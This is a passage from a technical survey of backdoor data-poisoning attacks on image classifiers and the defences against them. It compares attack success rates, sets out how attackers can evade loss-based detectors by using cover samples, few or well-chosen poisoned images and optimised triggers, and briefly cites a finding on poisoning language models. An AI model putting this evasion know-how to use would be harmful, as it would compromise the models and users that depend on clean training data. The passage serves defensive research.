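| Adaptive-Blend, Qi and colleagues | 150 | 150 | 76.5% | 0 of 500 | 1 or 2 |
| Adaptive-Patch, Qi and colleagues | 150 | 300 | 97.5% | 0 of 500 | 1 or 2 |

Adaptive-Blend best supports Li and colleagues' argument. In Guo and colleagues' tests, using almost 17 times as many poisoned samples raised its ASR by 31 points, but that was still lower than the patch's ASR with 150 poisoned samples. With one cover sample per poisoned sample, the ratio Qi and colleagues used, the larger attack would alter 5,000 images, as many as a BadNets attack at a 10% poisoning rate. But a backdoor that works four times in five is still dangerous, and ABL found almost none of the poisoned samples.

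At a 0.3% poisoning rate, cover samples gave the attacker no advantage against loss isolation, because ABL already did about as well as chance against Qi and colleagues' plain Blend attack. Adaptive-Blend, which adds cover samples, doubled the number of altered training samples and lowered the attack success rate by 12.5 points. The cover samples did help somewhat against defences that look for clusters in a model's internal features.

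Both adaptive attacks also get part of their ASR from using a stronger trigger at test time than in training. Without the stronger trigger, Blend with cover samples reached only 52.1%. Wu and colleagues found that at higher poisoning rates, models generally respond better to triggers that differ from the training version, so attackers who poison few images may gain less from a stronger test trigger.

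Cover samples made the clean-label frequency attack fail at both poisoning rates, so using more poison did not offset their effect. The resulting attack success rate of 2% was lower than the 6% for a model trained without poison.

Many rows of the table differ in too many ways to compare directly. Guo and colleagues' three attacks differ in their triggers, in whether the attacker changes labels, and in whether there are cover samples, so the gap between the patch's 99% and Adaptive-Blend's 51% can't be attributed to any one of these. The studies also trained different networks, and Guo and colleagues isolated 2,500 images while the other two studies isolated 500. Even nominally the same attack, Adaptive-Blend with 150 poisoned samples, had an undefended ASR of 51% in one study and 76.5% in another.

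The more reliable comparisons change one thing at a time. The two patch rows differ only in the number of poisoned images, and evasion reduced ASR by almost nothing. Two other comparisons only add cover samples, one to the full Blend trigger and one to the frequency attack, and both attacks lost a large part of their ASR. The evidence therefore supports Li and colleagues' argument much better for cover samples than for low poisoning rates.

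### Memorisation capacity

Whether a model can learn a backdoor is a separate question from how soon it learns one. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, answer the first question for problems with two classes. Suppose a linear classifier sorts photographs in which one corner pixel is always black. The weight on that pixel never affects a clean photograph, so training can give the weight any value. If the trigger turns the pixel white, a large enough weight will send every triggered photograph to the attacker's class without causing any errors on clean ones.

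Manoj and Blum call this kind of room the memorisation capacity. Let h be the true classifier and H the set of classifiers that the model could become. The capacity is the largest number k of separate groups of inputs for which, however someone labels the k groups, H contains a classifier that

- gives every input in each group that group's label, and
- agrees with h on clean data with probability 1.

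For linear classifiers with d input features and clean data that vary in only s dimensions, the capacity is at least d − s. With 1,000 features and clean data that vary in 900 dimensions, an attacker could in principle plant 100 different triggers at once.

To decide whether a particular attack is possible, Manoj and Blum count only groups that the attacker's permitted triggers can produce. If that capacity is zero, no backdoor can meet their conditions for success. If it is at least one, a backdoor exists, and the number of poisoned samples that is enough to plant it is of the order of

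(V + log(1/δ)) / ε,

where V is the VC dimension of H (a standard measure of how flexible a set of classifiers is), ε is the share of triggered inputs on which the attack may fail, and δ is the chance that the whole attempt fails. Reducing ε from 10% to 1% raises the number tenfold. The size of the clean dataset doesn't appear in the formula, so the poisoning rate can shrink towards zero as the dataset grows. Souly and colleagues later observed something similar in language models, where about 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size they tried.

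The theory assumes a learner that always finds a classifier with the lowest possible training error. Such a learner has no epochs, so the theory doesn't support the claim that a successful trigger must be learned early. In the black pixel example, a fainter trigger needs a larger weight. The ideal learner finds that weight whatever its size, but a real network would need more training steps to reach it. The result also assumes that every triggered training sample has the target label, which rules out cover samples.

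Manoj and Blum identify one disadvantage of a faint trigger that is unrelated to learning speed. It applies when a linear classifier has a limit on the size of its weights and the trigger shifts an input by no more than the margin, the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest clean sample. Given enough clean and poisoned samples, no classifier within the limit can fit all of them with the required confidence. The model therefore never fits some samples properly, and a defender could notice them.

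### Choosing which images to poison

Attackers who use fewer poisoned samples can recover some of the lost attack success by choosing the images well. In *Diversity Matters*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) poisoned 20 of the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10 (0.04%). When they picked the images at random, BadNets reached an average ASR of 81.22% and Blend 87.30%. Their selection method, DFCS, raised these figures to 98.32% and 96.40%.

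DFCS needs neither the trigger nor a surrogate trained on the victim's task. It passes every image outside the target class through a publicly available image model and records the resulting features, scaled to the same length. It then divides the images into as many clusters as there are images to poison, and picks the real image nearest the centre of each cluster. The aim is to make the average squared distance from each candidate to the nearest chosen image small:

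Δ = (1/n) · Σᵢ minₛ ‖hᵢ − hₛ‖²,

where n is the number of candidates, hᵢ is the feature vector of candidate i, and s runs over the chosen images.

Yang and colleagues justify this by comparing two versions of a single small training step. One uses the chosen images, and the other uses the average effect of poisoning each candidate. The difference between their effects on a triggered test image is at most

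η · L · √Δ + η · M · Γ.

Here η is the step size, L is how sharply the effect changes between similar images, and M is the largest effect of any chosen image. Each chosen image represents a group of candidates, and Γ measures how unequal these groups are in size. If one of two chosen images represents 90% of the candidates and the other 10%, they still count equally in training, and Γ is |0.9 − 0.5| + |0.1 − 0.5| = 0.8. The 20 images are a good substitute for the whole pool when they closely resemble the candidates they represent and their groups are about the same size.

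The controls suggest that choosing typical images helps, as does spreading them out. Picking a random image from each cluster, instead of the central one, lowered BadNets' attack success rate by 7.40 points. Random images with the same mix of classes did 10.96 points worse than DFCS. A method that tries to leave no candidate far from a chosen image, and so tends to pick outliers, reached a success rate of only about 51%. This may be because a model can fit an unusual photograph by memorising its peculiarities, without learning much about the trigger.

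The improvement was largest where random selection did worst. With one CIFAR-10 class as the target, random images gave an ASR of about 45% and DFCS about 89%. On Imagenette, a set of larger photographs, BadNets averaged 68.34% with 23 random images, varying widely between runs, and 96.10% with DFCS. Results also depended on how the victim trained the model, and with the Adam optimiser DFCS reached between 86.3% and 91.8% on CIFAR-10, depending on the settings.

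Earlier studies found less benefit from careful selection. Wu and colleagues compared random choice with three ways of picking images on which a normally trained model is uncertain, at poisoning rates of 1% and 10%. Random choice was best or close to it in most cases. LPS, which picks the images whose poisoning would most raise a surrogate model's loss, made no real difference with 27 images. These methods score images one at a time, at least within each class, so they can choose many similar ones. At 1% or more, random images probably cover the dataset well, so better selection would add little.

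Yang and colleagues don't compare the loss on poisoned samples with the loss on clean ones, and the defences they test inspect a trained model or its features. DFCS may well make the trigger faster to learn, but at most 20 of the 500 images that ABL isolates (4%) could be poisoned, so the unlearning step would act almost entirely on clean images.

### Backdoors from five images

An attacker who is free to design the trigger can use an even lower poisoning rate. Eminence, the attack in *The Eminence in Shadow* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2026), poisons 0.01% of the training set, or five images on CIFAR-10. It mixes a faint pattern into each image, as the Blend attack does.

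The attacker optimises this pattern on a surrogate so that the features of different triggered images lie as close together as possible. Feng and colleagues argue that this moves triggered images into a sparse region between the classes, where few clean samples constrain the decision boundary. A few poisoned labels can then determine the class of the whole region. They predict that the share of the region outside the target class shrinks exponentially with the number of poisoned samples.

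The attack success rate (ASR) for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 was 99.4% when the attacker changed the labels and 99.8% when the attacker left them correct. The trigger also worked when the attacker optimised it on a different network and different data. The best competing attack reached an ASR of 39.1% at the same poisoning rate.

Eminence needs fewer poisoned samples but more of other resources, such as surrogate data. The ASR was about 90% to 92.5% when the surrogate data equalled 5% of the training set, and exceeded 99% only when it equalled 15% to 20%. Fainter triggers were also less effective, with a modest ASR at 5% opacity that approached 100% only as the opacity rose to 20%. Feng and colleagues suggest that the faintest version is hard for the model to memorise, which agrees with Li and colleagues' argument that a trigger must be easy to learn.

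However, Feng and colleagues overstate how much less poison Eminence needs than BadNets. They list 7% as the lowest poisoning rate at which BadNets exceeds an ASR of 90%, which is 700 times the rate Eminence needs. But Li and colleagues measured an ASR of 99.52% for BadNets at a 1% rate, and Yang and colleagues measured 98.32% at 0.04%, which is only four times Eminence's rate.

An optimised trigger may fool even a model that has no backdoor, so it should also be tested on a model trained without poison, a control that ordinary patches hardly need. Guo and colleagues built an optimised trigger to attack their own defence. It sent 71% of images to the target class after training with 5% poison and 63% after training with none, so the poison added only eight percentage points. Feng and colleagues' main results don't include this comparison. Eminence's results are less likely to have this explanation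 because its optimisation doesn't aim at a particular class, but a trigger that makes all images look alike could still favour one class by chance.

Feng and colleagues report that the ASR stayed above 85% after ABL, but this isn't evidence that the model learned the poisoned images slowly. If ABL isolated 500 images and all five poisoned ones had the lowest losses in the dataset, 99% of the isolated set would still be clean. Triggered images with nearly identical features should push the network's weights in the same direction, so the model may learn these five quickly.

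## Defences that do not assume poisons are learned first

Cover samples and low poisoning rates defeat loss isolation by keeping poisoned samples from having the lowest losses, but they don't make those samples ordinary. A sample that a model learns unusually late can stand out as much as one it learns unusually early, if the defender looks for both. Other defences ignore the loss and examine a sample's internal features, or interfere with training until the backdoor is almost the only thing the model can learn. Several of these defences need some images known to be clean, which ABL does not.

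### Comparing whole loss curves

BaDLoss, the defence in *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*, treats any unusual loss curve as suspect. The defender mixes 250 images known to be clean into the training set, trains a model for 30 epochs on CIFAR-10, and records the loss on every sample after each epoch. Each sample then has a list of losses, s, and its suspicion score is

Σ ln(‖s − s_g‖ + ε).

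Here g runs over the 50 known clean images whose curves are most similar to s, ‖s − s_g‖ is the straight-line distance between the two curves, and ε is a tiny constant that avoids taking the logarithm of zero. The defender discards the highest-scoring 40% of the training set and trains a new model on the rest.

Suppose the loss on a clean image over four epochs is 2.0, 1.2, 0.7 and 0.4. A poisoned image with an easy trigger might have losses of 0.5, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01, and one with a slow trigger 2.5, 2.2, 1.9 and 1.5. Both curves are a Euclidean distance of about 2.0 from the clean one, so they look equally suspicious by that measure. A defender who isolated the images with the lowest losses at the fourth epoch would catch the first poisoned image and miss the second.

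The researchers looked for losses both above and below those of clean samples because the loss curves of the seven attacks they measured on CIFAR-10 had no common pattern. The loss on samples with a single-pixel trigger stayed above the loss on clean samples. With Narcissus, a clean-label attack that puts an optimised trigger on 25 images, the loss was higher than on clean images until epoch 10 and lower afterwards. The model learned a faint noise pattern slowly at low poisoning rates and quickly at high ones.

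They then planted all seven attacks in the same dataset, poisoning about 8% of the images, since several attackers could poison the same web-scraped images without knowing of each other. BaDLoss cut the average ASR from 81.12% to 7.98%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.76% to 88.43%. It stopped the slow single-pixel trigger almost completely, with an ASR of 0.92%, but only reduced SIG's ASR from 45.36% to 33.52%. The paper also reports an average ASR of 11.35% with BaDLoss for what appears to be the same experiment. Nearly all of the difference comes from the noise pattern, whose ASR is 6.16% in one table and 29.69% in the other, so the results probably vary considerably between runs.

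BaDLoss also cut the average ASR on ImageNet from 88.57% to 15.61%, with 1.2 million images and only 0.28% of them poisoned. Clean accuracy fell from 57.99% to 54.49%. The defence did worse on traffic signs when the researchers planted one attack at a time. The average ASR after the defence was still 32.70%, and the noise pattern succeeded on 67.26% of images.

Discarding 40% of a dataset to remove 8% is a crude filter. The next table shows why the researchers chose that figure for CIFAR-10.

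| Share of the data discarded | Clean accuracy | Average ASR | ASR of Narcissus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91.33% | 82.24% | 99.70% |
| 20% | 90.95% | 60.24% | 95.79% |
| 30% | 89.88% | 33.25% | 80.11% |
| 40% | 88.43% | 11.35% | 7.81% |
| 50% | 85.75% | 6.39% | 1.80% |

With a perfect ranking, discarding 8% would have been enough. Discarding 10% left the backdoors intact, so many poisoned samples must have had loss curves no more unusual than those of thousands of clean images. BaDLoss also discards clean images unevenly across classes. On traffic signs, it discarded 52.5% of the clean images in the rarest classes and 25.5% in the most common ones. A model learns rare classes erratically, which makes their loss curves look unusual too.

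### What a poisoned sample would have to imitate

A poisoned sample needs a high enough loss when samples are sorted to get past ABL, but to get past BaDLoss, its loss has to stay close to that of clean samples throughout the 30 epochs. The researchers suggest that an attacker might try this by adjusting the trigger's strength until the loss on each poisoned sample equals the average clean loss at every epoch, or by optimising the trigger directly, with a complete training run inside each optimisation step.

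They ran neither attack, and argue that the second would take too much computation to be practical. That is doubtful for small models. Zhao and Wressnegger trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 in about half an hour with one graphics card, so 50 such runs would take roughly a day. The argument is stronger for a model that takes weeks to train, though an attacker could still design the trigger on a smaller model and hope that the loss curve transfers.

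A poisoned sample could also evade BaDLoss without matching the average clean curve. The score uses only the nearest 50 of the 250 known clean curves, so resembling the hardest fifth of clean images could be enough. An attack with cover samples might come close to this without any optimisation. If the cover samples hold the poisoned loss on a plateau, as the earlier calculation suggests, a poisoned sample's curve could plausibly resemble that of an ambiguous photograph. This is a guess, because none of the attacks in the BaDLoss experiments used cover samples.

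### Prototype-guided robust learning

Guo and colleagues instead made use of the delay that cover samples cause. Their defence, prototype-guided robust learning (PGRL), needs 100 CIFAR-10 images known to be clean, ten from each class. It combines a method that checks labels with one that weights samples by their features.

The label check starts with a network trained for five epochs on only the 100 clean images. The network represents each image as a point on a sphere, and the average of the points for the ten clean cat images is the prototype for "cat". Each training image provisionally gets the label of its nearest prototype. The network then trains only on images whose provisional label matches the label in the dataset, and it repeats the check as it improves.

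A network this poorly trained can place nearly all images closest to the same prototype. To prevent this, PGRL also encourages provisional labels to spread evenly across the classes. When Guo and colleagues removed this step, clean accuracy fell from 92% to 16% and the ASR rose from 1% to 99%.

A made-up example shows why the check depends on cover samples. Suppose there are 2,500 poisoned images and 2,500 cover samples. The early network recognises 30% of the cover samples but mistakes 10% of the poisoned images for airplanes. The first round of training then includes 750 cover samples and only 250 poisoned images. A network that responded to the trigger alone would give "airplane" a probability of 25% instead of 50%. As the network gets better at recognising cats and trucks, even fewer poisoned images pass the check.

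Without cover samples, the same 250 poisoned images pass the check and nothing counteracts them. The network learns from them to associate the trigger with "airplane", so more poisoned images pass in each round until the backdoor is complete. The check can't stop clean-label attacks, because an airplane image with the trigger added is still correctly labelled "airplane".

The second method compares each training image's features with those of the known clean images that have the same label. If q measures how close an image is to the nearest of them, its weight in training is

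w = 1 if q > τ, and otherwise w = 2(q − q_min)/(τ − q_min) − 1.

Guo and colleagues set τ so that 90% of the training set gets the full weight of 1. The other 10% get lower weights, down to −1 for the most distant image. The network unlearns a sample with a negative weight until it no longer predicts that sample's label. The method catches poisoned images that form their own cluster, however quickly the network learned them. It misses poisoned images whose features blend in with those of clean images, as Adaptive-Blend's do at a low poisoning rate.

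The table gives the share of poisoned images that each method caught.

| Attack and poisoning rate | Label check alone | Weights alone | Both (PGRL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, 5% | 1% | 98% | 99% |
| Patch, 0.3% | 5% | 99% | 100% |
| Frequency, 5% | 0% | 91% | 93% |
| Frequency, 0.3% | 0% | 97% | 93% |
| Adaptive-Blend, 5% | 98% | 99% | 96% |
| Adaptive-Blend, 0.3% | 95% | 7% | 86% |

PGRL wrongly flagged no more than 3% of clean images in any of these tests. In the hardest case it missed about 21 of the 150 poisoned images, and the missed images were too few to plant a backdoor. All six final models had clean accuracy above 91% and ASR of about 2% or less.

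Because of the 7% in the last row, the model trained with weights alone had an ASR above 82%, surprisingly higher than the 51% Adaptive-Blend reached at this rate with no defence. The defence may have helped the attacker by unlearning the cover samples, which also carry the trigger and may also lie far from the clean images. The weights flagged about 1% of the images that were not poisoned. That is about 500 images, enough to include all the cover samples if there were about as many of them as poisoned images. Guo and colleagues don't say how many of the flagged images were cover samples.

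PGRL adds little training time compared with similar defences. Training took 4.4 hours, against 3.8 hours without a defence. With only one clean image per class, the ASR stayed at 1%, though clean accuracy dropped to 87%. The ASR was 2% or lower against WaNet and two newer attacks at a 5% poisoning rate, but Guo and colleagues did not repeat those three tests at 0.3%.

### The adaptive attack on PGRL

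Guo and colleagues then attacked PGRL themselves, assuming an attacker who knows the defence, the training data and the network. Such an attacker would keep the labels correct to pass the label check, and make the features of poisoned images resemble those of clean ones. The clean-label frequency attack with cover samples met both aims but rarely worked, so they trained a generator network to draw the trigger.

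The training alternates between two steps. First, PGRL trains a model on data poisoned by the current generator. Next, with that model's feature extractor f held fixed, the attacker adjusts the generator to reduce

Σ ‖f(g(x)) − v‖² over images of the target class + Σ ‖f(g(x)) − v‖² over all other images,

where v is the average feature vector of clean target-class images. The first sum hides the poisoned samples among clean airplanes. The second makes the trigger turn cats and trucks into something the model represents as an airplane.

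| ASR of the optimised trigger | No poison in the training data | 5% poison |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63% | 71% |
| PGRL | 64% | 66% |

With 5% poison, the attack reached an ASR of 66% against PGRL. But the same trigger fooled PGRL 64% of the time when it was trained on clean data, so the poison contributed two percentage points. Guo and colleagues conclude that the result is closer to an adversarial example than to a backdoor. The second sum rewards any pattern that a trained network classifies as an airplane, and such patterns often work on other networks too.

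The attack endangers the model's users, but no defence that cleans the training data could prevent it, because the attacker doesn't need to alter the data. For the same reason, the attack reveals little about how well PGRL resists backdoors. A stricter test would look for a trigger that fails on a clean model but works on one that PGRL trained on poisoned data. Guo and colleagues don't report such a test.

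### Making the gap instead of finding it

A defender who controls training can also create a difference in learning speed where the attacker has removed it. Trapping and Removing does this with a side branch that favours simple features, as does the honeypot. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) instead uses confusion training, which disrupts the ordinary task by training on clean images with random labels. These images are weighted much more heavily than the suspect dataset, but none of them contains the trigger, so the backdoor survives. The defender then flags the samples whose labels the network still predicts.

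Confusion training could work even against cover samples. It pushes the network towards responding only to the trigger. By the earlier calculation, when there is one cover sample per poisoned sample, such a network classifies every triggered image as an airplane, although its loss on the poisoned samples stays high. It would therefore predict the labels of the poisoned samples but not those of the cover samples, so checking the predicted label can identify the poisoned samples even though ranking by loss fails.

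The defence's performance depends on how many clean images it has. Qi and colleagues envisage between 250 and 2,000 for CIFAR-10. When Guo and colleagues gave it only 100, the same number as PGRL, it caught 64% of Adaptive-Blend's poisoned samples at a 0.3% poisoning rate but flagged 69% of the clean ones, which is worse than choosing at random. Even against a plain patch at that rate, it caught every poisoned image but also flagged 41% of the clean ones. In the runs with 2,000 clean images, it found almost all the poison, and the final models had an accuracy above 91% and an ASR below 9%. Their run took 5.5 hours, compared with 3.8 for ordinary training.

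HARVEY, from Zhao and Wressnegger, needs no clean images, but it hasn't given up the assumption that poisoned samples are easier to learn. After each of the 20 rounds in which it strengthens the backdoor in a reference model, it splits the data again, using the loss

C · (1 − p),

where p is the probability the model gives to the sample's label and C is a constant. Ordinary cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a good cut-off for one attack may be wrong for another. This loss always lies between 0 and C, and HARVEY cuts at C/2, which puts a sample on the suspect side if p is above 50%. By the end, the reference model is so biased towards the backdoor that it also suspects most clean images of the target class. HARVEY therefore uses the model from the first round to rescue those images before it trains the final model. The whole process took 0.95 hours on CIFAR-10, against 0.52 for ordinary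 training.

That cut-off could cause problems when an attack uses cover samples. A model that responded only to the trigger would give poisoned samples a probability of about 50% under Adaptive-Blend and 33% under Adaptive-Patch, at or below the cut-off, unless the early rounds had already separated them from the cover samples. Zhao and Wressnegger tested neither attack. They found that HARVEY is sensitive to how well the reference model learns the trigger. When they raised the gradient-ascent threshold from 0.01 to 0.02, the reference model learned the Dynamic and WaNet triggers less well, and HARVEY then sorted samples wrongly, especially with Dynamic.

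The attack they designed against HARVEY replaced some clean images with copies of a single airplane photograph, which a model memorises quickly, so that HARVEY would isolate the copies instead of the poison. The attack success rate never exceeded 2.57%, although clean accuracy fell to between 88% and 92%. The copies make some clean samples faster to learn but don't slow the learning of the poisoned ones, so the test doesn't show what would happen if the poisoned samples were learned slowly.

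### Resistance to noise and paths through the network

Another signal is how easily small adversarial noise changes a trained model's prediction on a sample. *Adversarially Robust Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2024) presents a defence, A-ABL, based on the finding that such noise rarely changes the prediction on an image with a solid patch, but easily changes it on a clean image or one with a faint trigger.

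A-ABL first trains an ordinary model for 20 epochs. It then adds noise of up to 2 brightness levels out of 255 to every training image and discards those whose labels the model still predicts confidently. On a dataset with 10% BadNets samples, only 0.13% of the remaining images were poisoned. With Blend, the figure was 10.04%, so the filter did not reduce the share of poisoned images. The last stage deals with faint triggers by adversarial training, in which the network learns from images with stronger noise, up to 8 levels, that disrupts a faint trigger too much for the network to rely on it.

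The defence needs both stages. Adversarial training alone reduced Blend's ASR to 3.37% but left BadNets at 100%, because the network learned the patch as a feature that survives noise. Filtering followed by ordinary training reduced BadNets' ASR to 4.53% but left Blend at 99.95%. Combining filtering with adversarial training reduced the average ASR across seven attacks to 3.00%, with a maximum of 6.88%.

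Zhao and Wressnegger tested low poisoning rates, one of the ways to slow the learning of a trigger. They plotted the loss for BadNets and found a clear gap between poisoned and clean samples at 10% poison and none at 1%. A-ABL doesn't need that gap, and at 1% it still reduced the ASR to 4.33% or less for all six attacks they tried. They didn't test cover samples or trigger fragments. Adaptive-Patch would be the interesting attack to test, since its patches are mostly faint in training and solid in the attack.

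A-ABL requires no clean images, but its average clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 82.90%, roughly 11 points below an undefended model's. Its last stage, adversarial training, calculates ten steps of noise for each batch, so it should take about 11 times as long as ordinary training. The resulting model also resists adversarial examples, but these are large drawbacks for a defender who only wants to remove backdoors.

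Mo and colleagues track how a sample's representation changes from layer to layer. When the model classifies an input as an airplane, their earlier detector, TED, ranks known images at each layer by their distance from the input and records the rank of the closest airplane. For a real airplane, that rank might be third in the first layer and first in all later ones. For a cat image with the trigger, it might be 200th, 90th, 12th and then first, because the network represents the image as a cat until the trigger's effect dominates. These ranks do not depend on when the network learned the trigger.

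Cover samples and fragments together made the paths of triggered images too similar to those of clean images for TED to tell them apart. The improved version, TED-LaST, uses the known labels when it tracks the ranks and gives more weight to the layers that best separate the classes. Mo and colleagues tested it on Adaptive-Blend, Adaptive-Patch and attacks of their own that also send one trigger to several target classes. Precision was above 90%, meaning that more than 90% of flagged inputs were malicious. The F1 score, which combines precision with the share of malicious inputs caught, was above 85%, so TED-LaST must have caught at least about 74% of malicious inputs.

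However, precision depends heavily on how common malicious inputs are. Suppose a detector has 90% precision and catches 80% of malicious inputs when half of all inputs are malicious. It would flag about 9% of clean inputs. On a CIFAR-10 training set with 150 poisoned images, the same detector would flag about 120 poisoned images and 4,400 clean ones, so its precision would be under 3%.

### How far to trust a defence's own tests

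Most of these figures come from researchers who tested their own defence and ran the competing ones themselves, and the competitors' results vary enormously between papers. The table gives the ASR that remained when three older defences were used on CIFAR-10 against an attack that adds a small patch to images and relabels them. The third defence looks for samples whose features change when the image is transformed. The first two rows come from Zhao and Wressnegger's tests of HARVEY, the third from Guo and colleagues' tests of PGRL, and the last from *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*.

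| Network and poisoning rate | ABL | CBD | Transformation-based defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow 16-layer, 10% | 4.46% | 1.06% | 99.97% |
| 18-layer, 10% | 0.37% | 1.48% | 0.01% |
| 18-layer, 5% | under 10% | under 10% | under 9% |
| 50-layer, 1% | 92.36% | 2.92% | 93.42% |

Changing the network was enough to make the transformation-based defence go from almost perfect to useless. A ranking of defences based on a single network could therefore depend on which network was chosen. The ASR also does not measure loss of clean accuracy. CBD looks consistent in the table, but its clean accuracy was only 73.05% in the last row, compared with about 88% in the first two.

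A change to the method partly explains ABL's high figure in the last row. The BaDLoss researchers found ABL's unlearning unstable, so they instead deleted the 15% of samples with the lowest loss and retrained the model. Li and colleagues had tried deletion with a smaller isolated set and rejected it because the backdoor survived. The isolation step must have failed as well, since 15% of CIFAR-10 is 7,500 images, more than enough to include all 500 poisoned ones. Even so, the paper partly compares BaDLoss with a version of ABL that Li and colleagues advised against.

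Competing defences can also get more help than a real defender would have. Zhao and Wressnegger ran ABL with six values of its threshold for each attack and reported the best result. A defender who doesn't know which attack is in the data, or whether there is one, could not choose a threshold this way. The 40% cut-off in BaDLoss raises a similar problem, because the researchers picked it after seeing the ASR of the same seven attacks on CIFAR-10. They applied it unchanged to the other datasets, which makes those results more trustworthy.

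The results of the adaptive attacks call for the most caution, because a team that attacks its own defence also decides when to stop trying. No test of BaDLoss, PGRL, HARVEY or A-ABL includes a working backdoor tuned to be learned at the right speed to pass that particular defence. Guo and colleagues were promoting PGRL when they reported that confusion training, given 2,000 clean images, could find nearly all the poison in Adaptive-Blend. This is better evidence for confusion training than another success reported by its designers, because it went against the testers' interests.
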